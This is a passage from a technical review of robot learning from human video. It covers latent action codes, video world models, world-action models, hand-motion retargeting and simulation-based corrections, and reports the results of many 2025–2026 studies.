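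Using more human video also raised the score on unfamiliar versions of the desk tasks. With the robot data fixed, the score rose from 56.9 to 72.4 as the team went from using about 10% of the human video collection to using all of it.

### Codes that record the wrong change

Real video contains many changes unrelated to the action, such as flickering light, passing people and camera shake. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) tested LAPO on simulated control tasks with moving distractions. LAPO had trouble finding useful codes, and plain behavioral cloning and an ordinary inverse dynamics model worked better.

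*Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) traces the problem to the frame the decoder is trained to reconstruct. The researchers rendered each simulated scene with and without distractions. Distractions ruined the codes with every image encoder they tried. When the decoder had to reconstruct the clean version of the next frame instead, the codes became as good as those from undistracted video, even though the networks' inputs still contained the distractions. Real footage has no clean version to use as a target.

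Camera movement is a particular problem in first-person video. In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave DreamDojo's encoder two identical frames. The code should have been close to zero, but it was about half as strong as for an ordinary movement. Shifting the picture slightly, as a small camera movement would, produced a response of similar size. After adaptation to a robot, DreamDojo also generated video in which the robot kept moving when its commands were set to zero.

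In internet video, people also enter and leave the picture. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained a model at Meta entirely on YouTube video. Its codes captured events such as a man walking into a room, and described movement by where it occurred in the camera's view. When the team applied the code for a man walking left to a video of two people, only the person nearest the corresponding position moved. A similar code made a flying ball in another video change direction and move left.

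These codes do not identify whose action matters, but they were still useful for a robot. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network to convert robot commands into codes, so that their model could predict the results of different commands. The network also needed the preceding frames, because the right code depended on where the camera was. In tests of moving a robot arm to a target position, the model planned about as well as a similar one trained on known robot actions. Of the experiments described here, this is the most direct evidence that codes from scraped video can help control a robot, but the task was only reaching, and adding more video did not clearly improve planning.

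### Codes that contain the future frame

A small code can also carry part of the second frame's appearance. Lee and colleagues explain that the reconstruction loss encourages this because, when the background changes, the decoder has to draw the new one, and only the code contains information about it. They prove that in a simplified model where both networks are linear, the best possible code always contains such information when the background varies enough.

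They tested LAPA on pairs of recordings in which two different robots, one of them simulated, made the same movement. The encoder received a first frame showing the original robot and a second frame showing the other one. If the code held only the movement, the decoder would have drawn the original robot in its new position, but it drew something resembling the other robot. The swap lowered a standard image similarity score by 7.3 decibels when the team compared the result with the original robot's next frame, but by only 1.9 decibels against the other robot's.

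Garrido and colleagues found a more reassuring result when they joined the beginning of one video to the end of another. Prediction error at least doubled at the cut with every type of code they tried, which suggests that the codes did not contain the entire next frame. If they had, the decoder could have predicted across the cut easily. The two findings are compatible, because identifying one of a few robots takes far less information than describing a whole new scene. Garrido and colleagues' model also predicted features from a pretrained video network instead of pixels, which may have made it less useful for the codes to store appearance.

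*CLAW* (2026) proposes measuring partial leakage by taking the code for an action in one scene and applying it in another where the same action occurred. A score of 0 means the code works equally well in both scenes, while a code that only copies the future frame scores close to 1.

### Remedies

Some remedies change the encoder's input. *LAFP* (2026) lists several, including CoMo, which replaces the second frame with the difference between the two frames to make copying harder. UniVLA uses features from a pretrained image network together with language to make the codes more relevant to the task. Lee and colleagues found that such features focus more on the objects being handled than raw pixels do.

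Another approach uses two versions of the same event, such as views from different cameras. The encoder computes the code from one view, and the decoder uses it to predict the next frame in the other. Background details specific to the first view don't help with this prediction, so training favors what the views share, which is mostly the action. This requires paired recordings, but most internet videos have only one view.

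Wei and colleagues adjusted DreamDojo's encoder by weighting errors on hands, robots and handled objects more heavily than errors in the background, grouping the codes for actions with the same verb, such as "pour", and pushing the code for identical frames toward zero. By their measure, the generated video's errors in following robot commands fell by 35% for the smaller version of DreamDojo and 30% for the larger. Policies improved less, with success rates in simulation rising by at most 5%.

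The most direct remedy is to add some true action labels while the model is learning the codes. *LAFP* cites several studies in which labelling around 10% of the data significantly improved the policies. Video of people has no true robot actions, so researchers need a substitute such as optical flow. The colors and textures of a scene have little effect on flow, which may be why it helped LAPT-Scale so much.

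But optical flow doesn't separate the hand's motion from the camera's, because turning the head moves everything in the picture. Xiang and colleagues discarded clips dominated by camera motion and still list camera motion as a likely cause of failure. Software could subtract the head's movement first, but it would have to estimate that movement from the video, and that estimate would have the same errors that affect hand tracking.

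## Can a robot learn by predicting what happens next in a video?

A model can learn from video without action labels if its task is to predict the video itself. The model receives part of a clip and predicts the rest, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and the real footage. Suppose a hand pushes a cup toward the edge of a table. To predict the next second well, the model must have learned that the cup starts to move when the hand reaches it, keeps its shape, and drops once it passes the edge.

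A world model is a model that predicts how a scene will change, usually in response to a given action. A robot can use one to compare possible actions before it moves. A world model can also generate extra training data or serve as the base of the robot's policy.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Many details of a video are impossible to predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A model that predicts pixels has to spend effort on them anyway. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model at Meta to predict compressed features of the video instead. They hid patches of each clip and trained an encoder E and a predictor P to minimize

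‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip and Δ marks where the missing patches were. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the correct answers. Without this precaution, the encoder could output the same features for every clip, which would make the predictions perfect and useless.

The training data included over a million hours of internet video, almost all of it from YouTube, so the results are a good test of scraped footage. Going from 2 million to 22 million training samples raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point. In a separate comparison, selecting YouTube scenes that resembled established research datasets added 1.4 points. The tests measured how well the model recognized actions and objects, not how much the extra video would help a robot.

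### Trying out actions before moving

To control a robot, the team froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID. It predicts the features of the next frame from the earlier frames and the arm's position and movement. Assran and colleagues call the recordings unlabelled, but they include the arm's movements.

The user gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The planner proposes many sequences of movements, predicts the features each would lead to, and chooses the sequence whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Franka arms in two laboratories picked up and placed unfamiliar objects this way, although the team had collected no data in either place. However, the tasks were simple, and the training data from DROID also came from a Franka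 arm.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026) predicts full video frames instead. The team started with Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA's video generator, and trained it further on 44,711 hours of first-person video. About 98% of this video was commissioned from people recruited through crowdsourcing, not taken from the internet. The team used latent actions in place of the missing action labels. They then replaced the layer that receives the actions and trained the model on recordings of the target robot with its real commands.

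Generating video is slow. The original DreamDojo model removed noise from each prediction in 35 steps and produced 2.7 frames a second. A faster version took four steps and produced 10.8 frames a second, but lost some accuracy over long sequences. The team used this version to plan in ten scenes where a robot packed fruit into a bag. Five versions of a policy each proposed a movement, DreamDojo predicted the results, and another model chose the movement whose result seemed closest to completing the next step of the task. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with choosing among the proposals at random, which was a weak baseline because some of the five versions were poor. In the more varied of two groups of policies, planning beat the best single version by 17%.

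### When the predicted physics is wrong

Generated video can look convincing and still be physically impossible. An object may vanish behind a hand or move before anything touches it. Gao and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to compare pairs of generated videos and judge whether objects persisted, kept their shape and moved because of contact. The volunteers preferred the larger DreamDojo model to Cosmos-Predict2.5 trained without the human video in 73.5% of comparisons, and the smaller one in 62.5%. Training on human video seems to make the physics more realistic, but because the volunteers only compared videos, the results don't show how often the better model is still wrong.

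Another test comes closer to measuring the errors that affect a robot's performance. The team ran several versions of a policy in 20 real scenes, then simulated the same attempts in DreamDojo. The simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.995, so the simulation was very good at ranking the versions. However, the simulated rates were often too high, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty generating subtle failures. A planner that relied on these predictions might choose a grasp that holds in the generated video but slips in reality. The model also did poorly at simulating uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving.

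### Turning failures into practice data

A recording of a failed attempt shows what the robot did wrong but not what it should have done. A human expert can supply the correction but has to watch the robot to do so. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026), a study led from ETH Zürich, instead used models pretrained on human video to generate corrections.

The researchers trained three models on about a million samples from EgoDex and two other research collections. A policy proposed movements, a dynamics model predicted their results, and a value model estimated how close a scene was to success. The policy and the dynamics model described an action by the position and orientation of the wrist and how far the hand was closed, a description that works for both people and robots. The dynamics and value models then learned from about 400 attempts at simple actions that a robot made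 without an operator. The policy learned each task from 25 teleoperated demonstrations.

The robot then made 20 attempts at each task. For moments in the failed attempts, the software searched for a successful attempt that had reached a similar stage in a similar scene. It used this example to steer the policy toward several alternative movements, predicted the result of each, and kept the movement with the highest estimated value. The team trained the policy on these corrections and the successful attempts, then repeated the process once.

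Average success over seven tasks on two kinds of robot rose from 40% to 81%. To check the corrections, the team recreated 30 situations where the robot had failed and had it carry out different proposals. The robot recovered 19 times with the top-ranked proposal, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest, so the predictions were informative about which proposals would work.

On the five tasks where the team tested the pretraining data, the full system succeeded in 85.3% of 75 trials. It succeeded in 52.0% without human video, and in 61.3% when the same amount of robot data from DROID replaced the human video. When the dynamics and value models learned from human video but the policy learned from DROID, it succeeded in 69.3%. In this comparison, about a third of the advantage over robot data came from better prediction and the rest from a better policy. The human video also differed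 from DROID in viewpoint and tasks, so it is unclear which property of the data helped.

A related method, RISE, uses a video model to generate whole practice attempts instead of correcting real ones. Its success rate on the same five tasks was 76.0%. When Chen and colleagues generated whole attempts with their own models, the success rate was 70.7%, compared with 62.7% for training without generated data. That difference is only six successes and could be chance.

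People still had to reset the scenes and record whether each attempt succeeded. The corrections worked best for small mistakes. All 14 near misses that the team examined produced usable corrections, but only 10 of 15 larger errors did. Three of eight hopeless failures produced "corrections" too, because the software did not always detect that the task had become impossible. Corrections of this kind made up about 7% of those used in training.

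### How a world-action model works

A world-action model generates movements along with its predictions, so it needs no separate planner. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues built one from Wan2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters. They added a second network, called an action expert, to generate the movements. It has as many layers as the video network and exchanges information with it at each layer.

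The model receives the current camera image, the instruction and the positions of the robot's arms. Each training example contains 32 future movements, which take about a second, and one future frame for every four movements. Training adds random noise to both, and the networks learn to remove it. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, give the calculation for a similar model. If y is the clean data, ε is the noise and t is the amount of noise, from 0 to 1, the model receives

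y_t = (1 − t)y + tε

and predicts ε − y. Subtracting t times a correct prediction from y_t gives back y. The total loss is L_action + λL_video, where each term is a squared prediction error and λ sets the weight of the video.

When the robot is working, the future frames and movements don't exist, so the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps. In Ma and colleagues' simulated tests, the robot carried out the first 24 movements, took new pictures and started again.

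### Is it worth generating the future?

The two networks exchange information through attention, which lets each part of the input draw on other parts. Researchers can block some of these connections, which determines whether the movements depend on the predicted future. Ma and colleagues compared three schemes after pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video. In the isolated scheme, the model predicts movements from the current frame alone, so the robot can skip video generation. In the mutual scheme, the model generates frames and movements together, and each can influence the other. In the inverse-dynamics scheme, it generates the frames first and then works out which movements would produce them.

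| Scheme | Same scenes as the robot demonstrations | New backgrounds and table textures | Full randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 76.3% | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Mutual | 81.3% | 58.0% | 32.9% |
| Inverse dynamics | 83.6% | 58.1% | 27.6% |

Using generated video of the future helped most in new scenes. The team also trained one model that could work with or without video generation. Turning generation on raised this model's success rate with new backgrounds from 48.4% to 57.0%, so the benefit did not come only from differences in training.

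Generating the frames before the movements is slower than generating both together, because it takes twice as many successive sampling steps. Yuan and colleagues' model, which uses the isolated scheme, produces a set of movements in 190 milliseconds. They report that existing models that generate the future take more than four times as long, or over three quarters of a second, which is enough time for a dropped cup to hit the floor.

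Yuan and colleagues also found that generating future video added delay without improving performance. On the RoboTwin benchmark, their model succeeded in 91.8% of trials without generating video, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for versions that generated it. Removing video prediction from training lowered success to 83.8%. They concluded that predicting video mainly helps during training, by improving the model's internal features.

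The disagreement probably comes from the test conditions. Yuan and colleagues trained on 25,000 demonstrations in randomized scenes, so the randomized tests were familiar, while Ma and colleagues used only demonstrations in plain scenes. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by training both designs on the same data with the same video generator. On familiar tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the two designs scored within about a percentage point of each other. After training on DROID and testing in new environments, the Fast-WAM design succeeded in 9.2% of simulated trials and the design that generated the future succeeded in 96.7%. On real robots, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. The Fast-WAM policy often handled the wrong object or gave up after a missed grasp.

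Models can also handle new scenes without predicting what happens next. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence trained on much more robot data, reached 65% in the same simulation.

Most of the delay also seems avoidable. In this kind of video generator, each possible future corresponds to one pattern of starting noise. Kapoor and colleagues trained a shortcut that converts a noise pattern, in a single pass, into internal features of the matching future without generating any frames. During training, they converted each real future back into its noise pattern, so the features always matched the recorded movements. The resulting policy succeeded in 91.7% of simulated trials with about a sixth of the delay, and in 85% of trials on real robots.

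### Is video alone enough?

All of these robots learned from some recorded robot actions. Ma and colleagues tested whether the human video needs action labels too. They pretrained models on the same 1,000 hours of first-person video with and without hand-motion labels, then gave each model the same robot demonstrations. With new backgrounds, the success rate was 13.0% for the model pretrained on video prediction alone and 34.8% for the model that also had motion labels for about half the footage. With further pretraining, the video-only model stayed near 13%, while the partly labeled model improved to 40.4%.

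In familiar scenes, the video-only model succeeded in 70.4% of trials, barely more than the 69.5% for a model trained without human video. Wan2.2 had already learned from a lot of general video, so more similar training may have added little. The experiment also used the isolated scheme, in which better predictions cannot directly improve the robot's movements. The labels came from a collection with tracked hands, so labels estimated from internet video might help less.

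DreamDojo's results also support this. Pretraining on human video without latent actions made the model's predictions slightly better on one test and slightly worse on another, while adding latent actions improved predictions on both. The differences were small, and Gao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predicted images, not robot success.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) reports gains from human video without using action labels or latent actions. The researchers started with a model trained on images and text and added two networks, one that predicts robot movements and another that predicts features of a future frame. They trained both networks on robot recordings, but only the frame predictor on human video. Because the two networks share the original model, what the model learned from human video could also improve the robot's movements. The researchers removed the frame predictor before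 using the robot, so it adds no delay.

As the amount of human video rose from zero to 1,500 hours, success on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks rose steadily, while success on the standard versions hardly changed. Training with raw clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, gave worse results than training on robot data alone. The clips helped only after the team kept only those with a steady camera and visible hands, about a quarter of the total.

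The two studies differ in when the model learns about actions and in what it predicts. In *Ego Guidance*, every training step combined human video with robot recordings that included actions, so the shared features had to remain useful for control. Ma and colleagues' video-only model received no actions until the final stage, when it had 50 demonstrations per task. Their model predicted compressed frames from which software can reconstruct the picture. When the *Ego Guidance* team tried that type of target, success on the altered tasks was 60.0%, compared with 76.2% when the target was features from an image-recognition model. Neither team tested the other's training schedule, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

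The evidence from real robots is weaker. The *Ego Guidance* policy completed 20 of 50 trials, while π0.5, which had learned from more robot data, completed 22. On the real robot, the team did not test a version of the policy trained without human video, so this result doesn't show how much the video contributed.

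## How is human hand motion fitted to a robot's hands?

To train a robot on a person's hand movements, researchers need a description of movement that works for both the person and the robot. A simple description, such as the wrist's pose and how far the hand is open, suits almost any robot but leaves out most of what the fingers did. A detailed one keeps every finger joint, but software then has to convert the human joint angles into those of a hand with different proportions, a step called retargeting. Both descriptions record only positions, not how hard the hand pressed.

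### One number for the whole hand

The 16 numbers that Ma and colleagues use for the two hands form the vector

a = [p_L, q_L, g_L, p_R, q_R, g_R].

L and R stand for left and right, p is the wrist's position, q is its orientation and g is the hand's openness. To find g from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger, they calculate

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed),

replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. They set the two reference distances separately for each dataset. Suppose d_closed is 2 cm and d_open is 10 cm. Fingertips 5 cm apart then give g = 3/8 = 0.375, so a robot's gripper would open to 37.5% of its range. Fingertips 12 cm apart give 1.25, which becomes 1.

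A single number for hand openness can't distinguish many grips. Fingertips on either side of a 7 cm jar lid give 0.625 whether the person is squeezing the lid or about to let go, and a pinch and a fist can both give a value near 0. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, left openness out of their human data because it is hard to estimate while a hand is holding something. Their model learned only from robot recordings when to open and close its grippers.

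### Matching every finger

For a robot hand with separate fingers, software usually looks for joint angles that put the robot's fingertips where the person's were. A typical version chooses the angles θ that minimize

Σᵢ wᵢ ‖fᵢ(θ) − xᵢ‖² + λ‖θ − θ_prev‖², with θ_min ≤ θ ≤ θ_max.

Here xᵢ is the position of the person's i-th fingertip relative to the wrist, fᵢ(θ) is where the robot's fingertip would be, and wᵢ sets how much that finger counts. The second term discourages sudden changes from the previous frame's angles, θ_prev. The last condition keeps each joint within its range.

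Sometimes no combination of joint angles within the robot's limits matches the person's hand exactly. For example, if a robot finger has two 4 cm segments and a middle joint that bends at most 90°, its tip can't come closer to its base than √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 cm. If the person's fingertip is 5 cm from the knuckle, the closest match is about 7 mm off.

EgoScale, a project by Zheng and colleagues at NVIDIA, used this kind of procedure to retarget human hand motion to the Sharpa Wave, a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). For each frame, a solver starts from the previous frame's answer and adjusts the 22 joint angles to fit the tracked hand while staying within the joint limits. A filter then smooths the result. The finger labels from human video therefore have the same form as commands to the robot.

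The team also pretrained policies with two simpler descriptions of hand motion. With wrist motion alone, the robot did poorly on every task, often closing its hand too early or holding tools too weakly. The second description used wrist and fingertip poses, which a small network converted into joint angles. This helped on some tasks, but small fingertip errors could turn into implausible finger positions, and the robot lost contact with cards and bottle caps. Joint angles gave the most consistent results, though the comparison somewhat favored them because the test robot had the same Sharpa hands that defined the angles.

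### Adding a little matched data

In most of EgoScale's human video, the cameras and surroundings differed from the robot's. To connect the human video to the robot, the team added a mid-training stage with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of teleoperated robot data. Both covered the same 344 tabletop tasks, with about 30 human and 5 robot demonstrations of each. The people wore cameras placed like the robot's, along with wrist trackers and the same sensor gloves that operators used for teleoperation.

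The team tested the policies on five tasks, including separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. Policies pretrained only on the large human collection beat those trained only on the matched data on most tasks, and policies that used both did best.

Mid-training also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed for a new task. With one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations, recorded with gloves and trackers, the policy scored 88% on folding a shirt. With the same number of each for each of three water bottles, it scored 55% on unscrewing them. Policies that skipped either the large-scale pretraining or the mid-training failed. Zheng and colleagues call these scores success rates, although their scoring rules for both tasks give partial credit, such as for folding one sleeve. They also call the result "one-shot", although it depended on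 the 100 human demonstrations per object as well.

The pretraining also helped the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose three-fingered hands, with seven degrees of freedom, could not copy most of the recorded finger motion. The team kept most of the trained network and added small networks to convert the G1's joint readings and hand commands. Wrist motion needed no conversion because both robots used the same format. The team included some G1 recordings in mid-training.

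On two tasks, putting a pen in a bin and placing dishes in a rack, human pretraining raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points over training on the G1 data alone. Each success rate came from 20 trials, so a 30-point gain is six more successes and its true size is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned general patterns, such as when to close the hand, that would still be useful for a hand with fewer fingers.

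### Why an accurate copy can still drop the cup

The motors in a robot's fingers typically push in proportion to the distance between the commanded position and the actual one. When a person holds a cup, their fingertips stop at its surface. A robot commanded to those positions moves its fingertips to the surface and then stops pushing. According to *OATH* (2026), following the recorded positions is not enough to produce contact forces.

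To grip the cup, the robot has to aim its fingertips at points slightly below the cup's surface. Suppose each finger pushes with 5 newtons for every centimeter between its actual and commanded positions, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Holding a 300-gram cup between two fingers takes about 3 newtons from each, so the commanded positions have to be about 6 mm below the surface. Hand-tracking errors are often larger than that, so the robot may squeeze too hard or miss the cup entirely, depending on the direction of the error.

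Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting*, tested how well copying hand motion works when the recordings are very accurate. They tracked hands and objects to within millimeters using 22 infrared cameras, then replayed the motion in a simulator with a model of a human hand. A replay succeeded if the object stayed within 3 cm of its recorded path and, where it mattered, ended at roughly the right angle. On average, only 7.3% of replays succeeded. The team also varied the set-ups slightly, which makes replaying a fixed motion harder. But because the simulated hand was human, differences between human and robot hands can't explain the failures.

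### Learning corrections in simulation

One solution is to let the robot practice in a simulator with reinforcement learning, using the copied motion as a starting point. At each step k, the robot receives the command

u_k = q_k + δ_k,

where q_k is the copied position and δ_k is a correction from a learned "residual" policy. The policy tries different corrections over many simulated attempts. It earns rewards when the object follows its recorded path and the fingers touch it as they should, so it can learn to press harder or shift a finger without having to discover the whole movement.

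With these corrections, the success rate in Yang and colleagues' simulation rose from 7.3% to 59.3%. A single policy handled all 14 objects, and it succeeded in 72.4% of trials with six objects not used in its training.

To transfer the motion to robot hands, the team matched points of contact instead of fingertip positions. The simulated human hand showed where each finger touched the object. The software then chose robot joint angles mainly by minimizing

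Σᵢ max(‖cᵢ(θ) − pᵢ‖ − 1 cm, 0)²,

where pᵢ is the place the person touched and cᵢ(θ) is the corresponding point on the robot's finger. Gaps of less than 1 cm carry no penalty. The team then trained a correction policy for each robot hand and tested it in simulation on 200 grasping and lifting movements.

| Robot hand | Copied motion only | With learned corrections |
|---|---|---|
| DexHand 021 | 0.5% | 79.0% |
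| DexHand 021 Pro | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| Shadow Hand | 14.5% | 82.5% |
| Allegro Hand | 50.0% | 76.5% |

Copying human motion worked far better on some robot hands than on others, but the corrections brought all four hands to a similar level. On a physical robot with two DexHands, the policy stacked paper cups in 7 of 10 trials, poured water in 6, passed a bottle between hands and stood it up in 5, and turned a bottle over within one hand in 3. The policy learned without any real-robot data, but it needed the infrared recordings.

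Other projects use similar corrections with different kinds of data. *DexMan* (2025) starts from ordinary single-camera video and adds a reward for firm contact. *Ego2Real* (2026) uses touch readings from people's hands to reward contact in the right places and penalize contact that comes too early. Simulators model contact imperfectly, and a policy may learn to exploit their errors. To reduce this risk, *One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) rewards the robot for aligning its finger surfaces with the object's surface.

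When the copied motion is poor, small corrections may not be enough. Oiu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Video2Sim2Real*, tested this on seven tasks, each with one video from a fixed camera that also measured depth. A robot that learned corrections to the copied motion succeeded in 52.9% of simulated attempts, though results varied greatly between tasks. When they ignored the person's motion and instead rewarded the robot for moving the object as in the video, with extra rewards for steps such as touching and lifting it, it succeeded in 15.7% of attempts. The copied motion therefore helped, even though its errors limited the result.

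Their own method reached 91.4%. It used the object's position to correct the robot's hand at a few important moments, such as first touch and release, and adjusted the motion in between to fit. They then used reinforcement learning only for small finger adjustments. On a real robot, the full system succeeded in 67 of 70 trials, with objects placed close to where they had been in the video.

### From an internet clip to a robot hand

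*Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of using internet video. Its system first tracks the hand with HaWoR, generates a 3D model of the object from a single frame, and follows that object through the clip. It uses the estimated size of the hand to work out the object's distance.

The system then fits the motion to a 22-degree-of-freedom Sharpa hand by searching in a simulator. This search produces commands for one clip, whereas reinforcement learning produces a policy that can respond to new situations. Every half second of simulated time, the software tries 1,024 variations of the next three seconds of movement. It favors those that keep both the hand and the object close to the reconstruction, and refines them over up to 32 rounds.

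An existing search method succeeded on 25% of 655 reconstructed clips, and the new system succeeded on 71%. Success meant an average position error under 10 cm and a rotation error under about 29°, which would be far too loose for many tasks. Most of the improvement came from a short warm-up in which the simulator held the object still while the robot hand found a better starting position. This helped because the first frame of a reconstruction often put the hand somewhere it couldn't hold the object.

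People checked the results and approved 500 movements, 53% of them from internet video. The team ran ten of these, including whisking, hammering and pouring, on a real pair of robot arms, aligning the starting positions manually and playing the motions at about half speed. This showed that an internet clip can become a movement a real robot hand can perform, but the team reported no success rate for the physical robot and trained no policy on the data.

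The team sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection already selected for hands touching objects, and only 83 (4%) passed its checks. The system assumes that objects are rigid, so it can't handle towels, and it reconstructs only the hand and one object, not obstacles or the rest of the scene. With a single camera, it can also be hard to tell whether a hand is touching an object or just passing in front of it. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* lists the scarcity of contact labels among the weakest parts of the approach.

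### VideoManip

*Dexterous Manipulation Policies from RGB Human Videos via 3D Hand-Object Trajectory Reconstruction* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training policies on reconstructed motion. Its system, VideoManip, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and corrects the contact between hand and object before retargeting, without reinforcement learning.

VideoManip must estimate each object's size as well as its shape. It gets a rough size from a language model, then tests scales from half to twice that estimate to find which best fits the video. Next, a separate program predicts which parts of the hand and object should be touching and moves the hand to match. In simulated tests on 20 objects, this correction raised the share of successful grasps from 30.7% to 63.75%. Five objects remained difficult, often because the hand hid part of them or the grasp looked right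 but wasn't stable. Adding two more videos of each of these raised the overall success rate to 70.25%.

One video gives only one example of a task, so the team generated more by moving the objects to new positions and shifting the robot's motion to match. In a test of pouring tea with the bowl in 15 different places, a policy trained on one example succeeded once, while a policy trained on 1,000 generated examples succeeded 13 times.

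VideoManip used only one human video per task and no robot demonstrations. Its policies succeeded in 44 of 70 trials (63%) on a real four-fingered robot hand. The seven tasks included closing a drawer and screwing in a light bulb. A system that generates video of a human hand doing the task and maps its motion onto the robot succeeded in 31.

However, the team recorded the videos themselves, with a nearly still camera and from angles that made reconstruction easier. Four of the seven tasks used videos described as "in-the-wild", which meant only that the team filmed them away from the robot. The experiments don't support the broader claim in Carnegie Mellon's announcement that any video will do as long as it centers on someone handling an object (Lindahl, 2026, *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*).

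### Can a large policy learn the match by itself?

Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested whether a policy trained on enough data from different robots could learn from people without special steps to make the people look like robots, such as drawing a gripper over a person's arm. They treated people as one more type of robot, but still gave human and robot movements a similar format, describing each as a change from the hand's current pose.

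The π0.5 model, which had already learned from many kinds of robots, was trained further on an equal mix of human data and robot data from the most similar task. For each of four tasks, the robot needed to know something that only the human data showed.

| Task | Shown only in the human data | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
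| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Bussing (clearing a table) | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show success rates, the bussing row shows a score for correctly placed items, and the last row shows sorting accuracy. Without human data, the robot put eggs into the cartons roughly at random. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports an overall improvement of about twofold, which fits the spice rack and dresser results but not the other two.

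The human data helped with both movement and planning. In the spice and dresser tasks, one part of the model chose the next step and another carried it out. Training both parts on human data worked better than training only one. For example, when only the planning part had learned from people, an instruction to pick up a spice bottle led the robot to reach for one that was already in place.

To find out when this kind of learning becomes possible, the team repeated the experiment with models pretrained on robot data covering 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scenes and tasks. Another version was pretrained on all of these combinations plus data from other types of robots. Human data gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, but large gains at 75% and above. On the egg task, more robot pretraining eventually stopped helping policies trained without human data, while policies trained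 with human data kept improving.

The model's internal features also changed. With little pretraining, they were very different for human and robot recordings, but they increasingly overlapped as the pretraining became more varied. Kareer and colleagues think this overlap allows the model to learn from people. This is plausible, but they observed only that overlap and performance rose together. They also ran just 20 to 40 trials per test, so they could have missed a small benefit at 25%, and the change may have been more gradual than the word "emergence" suggests.

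Human data was nearly as useful as a similar amount of the robot's own data for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser. For bussing, the robot's own data was clearly better, and human data helped about as much as data from a different type of robot.

The team recorded all 14 hours of this human data for the experiment, and none of it came from the internet. They recorded three hours each for the spice rack, dresser and bussing tasks, and five for the eggs. People wore a head camera and two wrist cameras, repeated each task many times, and tried to keep their hands in view. For the spice rack and dresser, they recorded in the same rooms where the robot would be tested. The experiment shows that a few hours of well-chosen human recordings can teach something new to a robot policy that has already been trained, but YouTube clips would lack the wrist views and the deliberate repetition.

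The need for varied robot pretraining may also depend on how much human data is available. EgoScale trained its policy first on over 20,000 hours of human video and then needed only 4 hours of robot data in mid-training, though it also used carefully matched human recordings. Kareer and colleagues added their 14 hours of human data at the end, after the model's features had formed.

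## What does video add to walking, balance and whole-body movement?

A robot learning to handle objects from human video usually needs an estimate of the action in each frame, but one learning to walk or dance can do without it because it can find the right motor commands by practicing in a simulator. Simulators model a robot moving on the ground fairly well, since engineers know its masses, joints and motors, and it often touches only the floor. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it involves many small contacts with things whose weight, stiffness and friction are unknown.

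Robots can learn to walk through practice alone. In *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control*, Allshire, Choi and colleagues (2025) note that reinforcement learning has taught legged robots agile movement without human motion data, but that someone has to tune a new reward for each behavior. The movements can also look odd, with what Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) describe in *DeepMimic* as peculiar gaits, unrealistic posture and unnecessary upper-body motion. A recording of a person helps with both problems. It provides a target pose for every moment, so the same reward works for walking, kicking and dancing. The recording shows the style and skill to imitate, and the robot learns in simulation how to control its body.

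### From video to a moving figure

Video filmed from the outside suits this purpose because it shows the whole body. In each frame, software fits SMPL, a standard digital model of the human body, to the person. A single camera again leaves the scale unknown, and VideoMimic, which Allshire and colleagues built at UC Berkeley, works it out from the person's height. It reconstructs the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points, resizes the cloud to fit a body of normal human proportions, and turns the points into a solid surface that a simulated robot can walk on.

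On test recordings, when evaluators aligned the whole estimated path with the true one, the estimated joints were on average 11 cm from their true positions, compared with 15 cm for the best earlier system. When they aligned only the start of the path, the error was 70 cm. Drift of that size doesn't stop a robot from walking, but it matters more when the robot has to put its foot on a particular stair.

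### Fitting the motion to a robot

Nearly all the real-robot experiments in this area use the Unitree G1, which is about 1.3 m tall, so software has to shrink the human motion. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, introduced a widely used method called General Motion Retargeting (GMR). It calculates a target position for each body part b as

p_b′ = k s_b (p_b − p_root) + k s_root p_root,

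where p_b is the part's position in the recording and p_root is the position of the pelvis. The number k adjusts for the person's height, and s_b and s_root are scale factors for the body part and the pelvis.

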